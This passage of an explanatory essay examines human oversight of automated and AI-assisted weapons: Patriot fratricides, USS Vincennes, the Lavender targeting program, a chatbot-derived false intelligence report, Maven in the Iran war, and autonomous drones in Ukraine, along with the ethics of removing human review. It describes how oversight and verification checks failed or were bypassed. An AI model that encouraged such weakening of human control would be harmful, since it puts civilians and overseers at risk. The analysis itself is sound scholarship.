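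An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this criticism hindsight, and Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

The Defense Science Board and Hawley, in his 2007 review, looked at the same 11 Patriot engagements from the campaign. The Board called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", while Hawley called the rate of fratricide unacceptable.

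| What it measures | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening ballistic missiles stopped | 9 of 9, one of them "probable" | 100 per cent |
| Engagements in which Patriot hit a friendly aircraft | 2 of 11 | 18 per cent |
| Coalition sorties that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005 per cent |

The first row mattered most to the soldiers Patriot protected, and no ballistic missile harmed any of them. Batteries let six other Iraqi missiles pass because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The second row matters more to a crew about to fire, because it gives the share of past engagements that killed friendly aircrew. *Machine Failing* gives a higher figure, three in 12, by including the F-16 incident, but Patriot was the target in that incident.

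The 18 per cent figure also depends on how few missiles Iraq fired, as the earlier calculation from the air traffic showed. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic protocol. The force had prepared for such attacks but did not face them in Iraq.

### Why the safeguards failed together

The British board found eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss. The first was the computer's very broad description of an anti-radiation missile, which covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought the description should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. This would have reduced false alarms, at the risk of missing a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

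Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot confused aircraft with missiles, but the Army had not fully corrected the problem in the software or covered it in training or procedures. The people who had to judge the system's warnings therefore did not have this reliability data.

IFF should have caught the mistake, but the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft over Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes to challenge the Tornado in it. The British board thought the missing communications equipment might have contributed to the lack of codes. If so, the delayed shipment of that equipment deprived the crew of both a wider view of the sky and a second way to identify the aircraft.

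The Defense Science Board described a Patriot battery as "very much alone" on the battlefield and wanted better links between air defence systems. Better links would probably have saved the Tornado, but the batteries that detected the F/A-18 were already in touch with their headquarters and passed the same error on to it. A link helps most when it brings in different information, such as a flight plan from the people who sent the aircraft.

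The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained by the Army's standards, though FlightGlobal describes its members as newly trained. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and at battalion headquarters.

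Trust in the machine is harder to separate from the other causes. Volunteers in laboratory studies came to rely on a machine that performed consistently without being told to, whereas Patriot crews belonged to an organisation that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and almost no other information. A sceptical operator might also have fired, because holding fire against a real anti-radiation missile could have killed everyone in the van.

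### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, a general in charge of air defence asked Hawley's team how the Army had got into this position. The team mostly blamed decisions others had made years before. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining work to the operators. The Army then assumed that operators could make up for known classification errors, but never tested this.

That is the background to Hawley's remark that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American rules had long required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, people thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement.

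Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a decision to shoot or not must result from "conscious problem solving and discernment". They also described a problem with supervisory control, in which forces automate a task because they think the machine does it better than people, then rely on people to notice when the machine is wrong.

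Hawley had argued along these lines since 1992 and unsurprisingly found support for his view in the shootdowns. But the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control and for training that includes confusing situations and surprises. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because he thinks operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrived together.

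### What the Army changed and what later tests found

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. Patriot units did not fire again in the campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

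Engineers later replaced the standby arrangement with Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes it as a step back from fully automated firing. It also removes the ambiguity that led to White's death, because readying a launcher and consenting to an attack are now separate acts.

A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode but typically use the automatic one. The manual-mode rule protects only aircraft that the computer classifies as aircraft. It would not have protected the Tornado, which Patriot had classified as an anti-radiation missile, or the F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic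 missile.

Instructors also added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

Hawley's 2007 review reported that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during a test of new software meant to correct many of the 2003 problems. The test crews were poorly prepared, so the result reflects their training as much as the software. A few years later J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

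### USS Vincennes, 1988

Fifteen years before the invasion, an American crew shot down an airliner even though their system's data were correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system showed Iran Air Flight 655 climbing, but the crew identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. They launched two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

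The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, and both that investigation and later inquiries mainly blamed human error. One explanation was that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation. *Machine Failing* recounts that later researchers put more weight on information overload and the displays. The screen showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had pushed for an indicator of this in the 1970s. Jaffe's managers replied, among other things, that space was limited and that operators already had a lot to read.

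The crew may also have confused two aircraft because of a changed track number. Aegis gives every aircraft a track number, and it may have automatically moved the airliner to a new number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft. In that case, calling the data correct would be an overstatement, because the system did not alert the crew that the number had changed.

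### What approval and veto achieved

In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes decided to fire, which is human-in-the-loop control, and they had far longer to decide than the Patriot crews. They still shot down an airliner because they themselves had the facts wrong. In 2003 the Patriot system misclassified aircraft, and its operators failed to stop the errors because they either accepted the classification or set off an attack by accident.

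Nobody knows whether a fully automatic Aegis would have fired on Flight 655 given the same track. Identifying an aircraft as an airliner is much harder than measuring its altitude correctly.

The problem recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down. Its crew ejected. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the ship's command team could not help restore it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

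These cases cannot show which design is safer. They became famous because they went wrong, and nobody has published a matching count of the times an operator checked again and held fire, or of the missiles that got through while an operator hesitated. The nine Iraqi missiles don't settle the question either, because it is unknown how many a crew could have stopped if a person had had to approve each shot. The 18 per cent error rate is also very rough. Even if all 11 engagements had been alike, two mistakes would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The engagements also differed, since one crew faced a silent aircraft and another a missile that did not exist.

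## Human approval in recent wars: targeting software and autonomous drones

The Patriot crews of 2003 had very little time to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. Staff who choose ground targets seldom face such a deadline, so they should be better able to check a machine's recommendations. Israel and the United States both say people approved the attacks their software helped plan in Gaza and Iran, but Israeli officers have described approvals that took about 20 seconds. In Ukraine, jamming has given both sides a reason to build drones that can complete an attack after their operators lose contact.

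### What Lavender did, and who checked it

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that quotes six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns which features known members share, such as patterns of communication, and searches for them in everyone else. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, and the list of targets reached 37,000 names at its peak. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked person entered the family home, which the air force then bombed, usually at night.

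Lavender only recommends targets, and an officer formally authorised each strike, so a human was in the loop. The officers and the Israeli military disagree about what authorising a strike involved. The military gave its account in a press statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | The Israeli military |
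|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that rates people and marks suspected militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| What its output meant | In effect an order, for junior militants | An aid to analysts, not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Check on identity | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the person was male | An independent examination by an analyst |
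| Civilian deaths allowed | A preset limit, at times 15 or 20 for one junior militant | An individual assessment for every target |

Some of this disagreement may arise because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. But they also contradict each other about the software. The military says it has no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. Yet +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that did much the same. It found people who resembled known militants, and the unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The officer said people made the final decisions.

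The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm their account. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, including Lavender, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. The officers' account is detailed and consistent, but it remains an allegation, and the Israeli military denies it.

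### How a 90 per cent figure replaced the checks

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff concluded that the software had marked 90 per cent of them correctly, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If their account is true, it is a rare public example of an army using a measured accuracy rate to justify less human checking.

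The 90 per cent figure was an estimate of Lavender's precision, and a random sample is a good way to estimate precision. If the sample contained 300 people and the staff judged all of them correctly, the true figure for that list was probably between 86 and 93 per cent. At 90 per cent, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who did not belong on it.

The sample measured the accuracy only of the list it came from. One senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. This added people whom the software rated as less likely to be militants, and the earlier sample did not measure how many of them were militants. The Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on the longest list were militants, that would be 33,300 people,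 more than the highest estimate. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every member of both organisations. Unless the estimates were too low, the longest list was probably less accurate than the sample, or "militant" had come to include people who did not fight.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers, as well as employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom this person did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker on the list as a correct identification. The 90 per cent figure measured "affiliation", whereas the legal test is whether someone is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities.

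The remaining check could not catch most of these errors. An officer listened for a male voice, assuming that a woman on the list was a mistake because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. But according to the senior officer, a common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or an older brother, who would pass this check. The same officer estimated that each target took 20 seconds and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five ordinary working weeks.

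The senior officer said that staff checked more carefully at first and stopped once they saw that the system was usually right. Volunteers in the laboratory similarly came to rely on a machine that performed consistently. But the army had also removed the requirement to check, so even a fully alert officer was still allowed to approve a strike after confirming only the person's sex.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgement, but supporting this argument would require comparing the system's error rate with that of human analysts, and none of the officers gave such a comparison. Another said there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. This argument is less convincing, because the shortage of time came largely from the army's own decision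 to treat every member as a target regardless of rank. In earlier wars, officers had cross-checked the evidence on a few dozen senior figures one by one.

The officers said they still had to consider civilian deaths, but they compared them with a limit set in advance. The Guardian reports that the limit rose and fell during the war and was once as low as five. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the newspaper that a military cannot set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets and assume that each strike will be proportionate. Improving Lavender's accuracy would not have resolved this objection, which concerns the people around the target.

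### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, and other outlets repeated the details.

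Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent out the report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was actually carrying.

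Nobody appears to have caught the mistake until shortly before the operation, when armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN did not explain what prompted them to look or how they recognised the error.

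The account comes from four anonymous people. Ynet reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is one person's judgement of what China would have done.

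A human was in the loop throughout, since the chatbot did not control a weapon and people would have ordered the boarding. But Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given the people preparing the operation a reason to check sooner.

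CNN's account, as relayed by Schuler, mentions no earlier test of how accurately the chatbot identified cargo. It also reports that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, but the evidence does not establish that, because an analyst who was merely rushed could have sent out the same report.

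The officials who stopped the operation had more time than the Patriot crews, because a cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, and waiting another hour would have done little harm. Once someone thought to examine the source, they had both the power and the time to change the outcome.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and software generated hundreds of the strike coordinates, Military Times reports, citing The Washington Post. The main program was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and surveillance data and proposes targets. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

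One of those models was Claude, made by Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed its use through two sources but says the Pentagon had not explained exactly what Claude did. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over guardrails the company demanded, including one that would have barred the military from using Claude to power fully autonomous weapons. That restriction would not have covered software that recommends targets to a person.

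One missile strike that day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Some counts are 175 or higher. Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school, according to preliminary findings that CNN obtained and Military Times relays. Investigators also found that others had missed an analyst's note about the school and that the military's systems did not share information with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

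AI's role in choosing the school is still unclear. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame humans. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary of press coverage by the aggregator Particle.news.

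Human error and reliance on software are compatible explanations. If a program proposes a building because a database lists it as military, and an officer checks the proposal against the same database, the two will agree whether or not the building is now a school. Patriot batteries similarly agreed in 2003 on a missile that did not exist. To catch the error, the officer needs a different source, such as recent imagery or the analyst's note.

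A test of how well software recognises buildings would not have revealed this danger either, because the database had the building's location right but its record of the building was out of date. Public figures on Maven give the number of targets it can process but not the share of its proposals that were wrong, so nobody outside the military can judge what evidence commanders had before the war that the lists were sound.

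If a careful review, with fresh imagery and a search for notes in other systems, takes one person 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. Checking 5,000 targets a day would take 313 people. An army as large as the American one could assign that many. It could also review fixed buildings before a war begins. The error about the school predated the campaign, so the speed of the first day does not explain why nobody had corrected it.

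Military Times reports that whether a human had verified the target became a central question for the inquiries, and that the people asking were still waiting for an official explanation. Cooper's statement covers only approval, which is different from verification.

Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that Palantir later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could help, since software can repeat the check thousands of times without fatigue. But the check can only find information that Maven can access, and some of the relevant information about Minab was apparently in systems that were not connected.

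The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and extends AI support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", Schuler reports. At the end of September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

### Why jamming favours drones that finish alone

In Gaza and Iran, somebody could in principle have stopped any strike until the bomb or missile was released. An operator in Ukraine may lose that ability earlier because of jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by live video over a radio link. The link gets worse as the drone nears its target, because it is flying away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammers.

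In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer with an equally powerful transmitter, the jammer is 100 times closer, so its signal at the drone is about 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal when the drone descends. The connection therefore tends to fail in the last few seconds of the flight, when steering matters most.

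The usual remedy for a lost link is terminal guidance. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the video, and software then tracks it and steers the drone into it. As with the Switchblade, a human is in the loop for the choice of target but cannot cancel the strike once the link is lost. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and a civilian could enter the strike area in that time.

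Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. By those figures, a force needs on average five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and one or two with it. This is a large military advantage, and it may also spare some bystanders, because fewer drones miss and crash elsewhere.

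However, these are broad estimates, not results from a controlled comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. A hit rate also counts any strike on what the pilot marked, even if it was a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

Both armies also keep pilots in control despite jamming by flying drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it lets the pilot watch and steer until impact.

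### The test near Bakhmut

Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to the pilot, but Ukraine has also tried drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026 Ars Technica reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a one-time Ukrainian test. In the opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, which cites that report and one in New Scientist, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) says that ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. It was probably the first time that such drones had killed people.

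By this account, the human was out of the loop. Somebody chose the area and launched the drones, and AI then identified the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He is also the cited source for the claim that AI identified the targets, and as a manufacturer he has an interest in making such weapons sound effective.

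The boast is about how lethal the drones are, which is a poor guide to whether they can tell lawful targets from protected people. "Everything" in a field could include a medic or a wounded soldier. If the operators had good reason to think that only enemy troops were there, that knowledge protected civilians far more than the drones' ability to recognise targets did. The article mentions no test record from before the attack. A single attack by ten drones provides almost no evidence of how often they would pick the wrong person in a busier place, or whether they would detect someone surrendering.

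### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing The New York Times, describes the drone as resembling a small model aeroplane and using experimental AI guidance. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near sheltering people. A forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and used a commercially available Nvidia chip to steer.

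The deaths and the missing communications link are the best-supported findings, because investigators could examine the wreckage. It is harder to establish why the drone hit the building, because wreckage can show what equipment a drone carried but may not show what its software had detected.

The drone's classification depends on its instructions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim. If they told it to search for propane tanks in general, it was an autonomous weapon with a human out of the loop. If they directed it to the tanks at one particular station, they had chosen the target, and the drone was closer to a guided missile that went off course. In either case, nobody could divert or stop it after launch.

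These deaths apparently resulted from the drone's failure to fly over a building, so a high score for recognising propane tanks would not have prevented them. The relevant evidence would have been a record of complete flights through built-up areas, which the article does not mention. Even if the drone had flown perfectly, it would have set off an explosion at a petrol station, where the people who launched it could not see who was filling a car.

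Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that such cases leave a gap in the law, because prosecutors must prove that a commander intended a particular crime, which is difficult when the commander never saw the victims. Other lawyers reply that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon remains responsible for taking precautions beforehand. Their argument for this duty is persuasive, since anyone who sends an unsupervised explosive drone into a town can foresee that it may kill residents. But prosecutors would still have difficulty proving intent in a criminal court.

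Proof is also hard to collect. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when a jammed drone flies without a link, its users may be unable to verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. Armies therefore get the least data from the missions for which they most need error rates. A second drone could film the attack from a safe distance and show what the first one hit, but not what its software had identified the target as.

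## Whether proven reliability can replace human judgement

Armies get little data from drones that fly without a link to an operator, but they may one day have good evidence that a machine attacks the wrong people less often than soldiers do. They would then have to decide whether soldiers should still approve or watch each attack.

### The case for relying on a better machine

The roboticist Ronald Arkin begins *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* by describing how badly people behave in war. Soldiers take revenge for dead friends, misread unclear orders and learn to see the enemy as less than human, and a century and a half of humanitarian law has not stopped them. Arkin thinks robots could do better, partly because a robot does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to slow down. A robot could hold its fire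 until the evidence was clear, because the army would lose only a machine if the driver turned out to be a bomber. Robots could also have better sensors, combine more information and act without anger. Arkin adds that they need not share the weakness of the USS Vincennes crew, who apparently fitted what they saw to the attack they expected.

The United States has made a similar case at the UN talks, where it has said that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. Combined with the experiments on human oversight, this gives an argument for removing people:

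1. People oversee weapons in order to prevent wrongful attacks.
2. Trials show that a particular machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than people would in the same situations.
3. People who review the machine's choices make the results worse.
4. The force should therefore reduce that review.

Arkin's claims are narrower. He wants robots used only in situations of "bounded morality", meaning the specific missions that engineers designed them for. His examples elsewhere are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He expected robots to outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", had tested his prototype only in simulation, and supported a moratorium in the meantime. But he thinks there might be a moral duty to use a robot that did outperform soldiers. That argument is hard to dismiss, because if soldiers attacked wrongly in 10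 of every 1,000 encounters and robots in 5, a force that kept using soldiers would be accepting five avoidable wrongful attacks per 1,000 encounters.

### Comparing machines with soldiers

Nobody has reliable figures for how often soldiers attack wrongly per encounter. Arkin cites surveys and histories of war crimes, which show that soldiers commit them but do not measure this rate. Testers would need about 4,700 realistic trials of soldiers, and as many of the robot, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. The soldiers would also know that nobody was going to die. Without real fear or anger, they would probably behave better than in war, so the trials would hide much of the weakness that Arkin wants to remove. The trials could also make the robot look more reliable than it is, unless somebody was trying hard to fool it.

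Some atrocities also start with an order. A robot that feels no hatred will not massacre a village out of revenge, but it may massacre one if a commander tells it to, and Arkin acknowledges that armies may not want robots that can refuse orders. A trial of how well the robot identifies targets would not reveal this risk, because the risk depends on who gives the orders.

In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) thinks Arkin underestimates how hard it is to tell who is a lawful target. A robot targeting armed men has to distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella. Software has become much better at that since 2016, but a man with a rifle may not be a lawful target, since in some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Similarly, a tank may be a decommissioned one that children climb on in a playground. Sparrow accepts that restricting where robots operate could make the problem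 much easier. He concludes that the usual criticisms do not rule out ethical use against some kinds of target, though he thought use against infantry in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled give some support to the claim that human review makes results worse, but only for tasks such as identification, where researchers could mark each answer right or wrong.

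### Attacks with no agreed correct answer

Whether an attack is proportionate depends on much more than what the target is. Sparrow lists the military advantage of destroying it, other ways of attacking it or achieving the same goal, and the chance that the force will get another opportunity. Two competent commanders could weigh these factors differently. Testers can check whether a drone has found a radar, but they have no correct answers to check against when judging whether destroying it was worth the risk to a family next door.

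Testers could try to create a set of correct answers from expert judgements. If 20 experienced commanders and military lawyers reviewed a proposed strike and 19 called it excessive, a machine that went ahead would clearly have failed. If the panel split 11 to 9, there would be no correct answer to compare the machine's decision with. Such a test could usefully show whether a machine avoids obvious breaches, but it would measure only whether the machine agrees with the panel, given the facts in the file.

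The case for replacing people with machines depends on having shown that the machine judges proportionality better, and trials can't show that if nobody can score either one's judgements. Defenders of autonomy can also point out that nobody has shown people to be good at proportionality. This weakens the case for trusting people, but it isn't evidence that machines do better.

Counting wrongful attacks also leaves out lawful attacks that a person would refuse to make. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's time as a soldier in Afghanistan, when a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, but a weapon programmed to attack anyone it legally could might have attacked her. In a trial scored only on legal errors, the soldiers' restraint would count as a missed target.

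These difficulties mostly disappear when no one is near the target. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over empty sea only has to identify them correctly and hit them. For such weapons, the argument for reducing human review is strong, and navies have largely accepted it.

### Responsibility and dignity

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked whether it might be wrong to let machines choose whom to kill even if they saved lives on average. The ICRC has similar ethical concerns about weapons that target people. If Heyns is right to worry, preventing wrongful attacks is only one reason to have people oversee weapons.

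One concern is that nobody may be held responsible for a death. Arkin replies that robots are not moral agents, so a human is always responsible, as with any other weapon. He would hold scientists, manufacturers, policymakers, commanders and soldiers to account for breaches of the law. This is right in principle, but when so many people share responsibility, each can blame someone else.

When a pilot bombs the wrong house after an honest and careful mistake, there may be no one to blame, just as when a machine makes the error. But the pilot can explain why he believed the house was a legitimate target, and the family loses that explanation when a machine picks the house. Reliability evidence can make up for some of that loss. If a commander has read that a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 50 and launches it over a market anyway, investigators know what risk the commander accepted.

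The objection from dignity is separate because it also applies to killing lawful targets. Sparrow bases his argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat even their enemies in war as persons. Sparrow argues that killing by robot fails to show enemies that respect. He acknowledges that the argument works best if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, as an artillery shell is, the disrespect depends on convention, meaning what people take such a killing to express. Sparrow thinks that is still enough to justify a ban. Conventions can matter morally. Societies differ in how they treat the dead, for example, but leaving an enemy's body to rot can still be a grave insult.

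A civilian who would survive if a machine did the shooting could fairly ask why they should die to protect an enemy soldier's dignity. Sparrow discusses a version of Arkin's argument that appeals to people's consent, and objects that it still depends on the assumption that consequences settle the question. Someone who believes that some ways of killing are wrong in themselves will not change their mind because a machine makes fewer mistakes, so no reliability trial could settle this disagreement. The disagreement applies only to weapons that kill people, since shooting down a missile disrespects no one.

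### Reliability as a condition of judgement

Reliability evidence might instead be something that people need in order to judge an attack at all. The argument, which builds on the views of Devitt and the ICRC, goes like this:

1. To judge an attack, a person has to foresee its effects.
2. When a machine identifies or selects the target, that foresight rests on evidence of how the machine behaved in similar conditions.
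3. Without such evidence, neither approval before firing nor a veto during firing lets a person judge the attack.

The law supports the claim about foresight, because proportionality compares the harm an attacker expects with the advantage they anticipate. But the claim about evidence is too broad.

Software that nobody has tested in a region might mark a truck there as a rocket launcher. If a drone operator then watches the truck on live video for ten minutes, sees its crew loading rockets, and checks that nobody else is nearby, they can judge the target without knowing the software's error rate, because the software only showed them where to look. They still need evidence that the missile's guidance will bring it to the truck, but guidance is much easier to test than recognition.

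So approval can work with untested recognition software if the operator has good information of their own and enough time to use it. A veto is much less secure because the operator would have to finish checking before the weapon fired, and the software might meanwhile select a second truck that no camera covered.

The operator's information can also disappear. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target in several ways, through its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If an enemy cuts its communications, only the image recognition is left. Devitt thinks this single check might not justify an attack and the drone might have to withdraw. A good test record for all three checks together would be weak evidence of the drone's accuracy with image recognition alone.

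### Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan

Separate sources are not always independent, as a mistake by a US Army Ranger platoon shows. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading the platoon through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. After about twenty hours, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

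If each of three sources wrongly reports enemies one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in 1,000 times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

But if the snipers and gunners see enemies partly because the intercepts have led them to expect some, all three sources could be wrong together almost one time in ten. Ramos does not say whether this happened. If it did, the error would resemble the one in the Patriot batteries in 2003, when a second report of the same false track made everyone more confident.

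Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. This did not heal the wounded men, but it made clear who had decided. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports. He opposes letting it make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

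It is a little odd to use a human mistake as an argument for human judgement, and the story supports only part of what Ramos concludes from it. It shows that an experienced leader with several sources can be wrong, but not that a machine would have done better, since software that received the same reports might have agreed with them. One firefight also cannot establish that AI "structurally cannot" replace a person in such fighting, because that is a prediction about technology, and engineers have overturned many such predictions.

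### Too many errors to check, or too few to notice

Some critics doubt that oversight can work whatever the machine's record:

1. If a machine is often wrong, its overseer has more errors to catch than they can manage.
2. If a machine is hardly ever wrong, its overseer stops looking for errors.
3. Every machine is one or the other, so human oversight fails either way.

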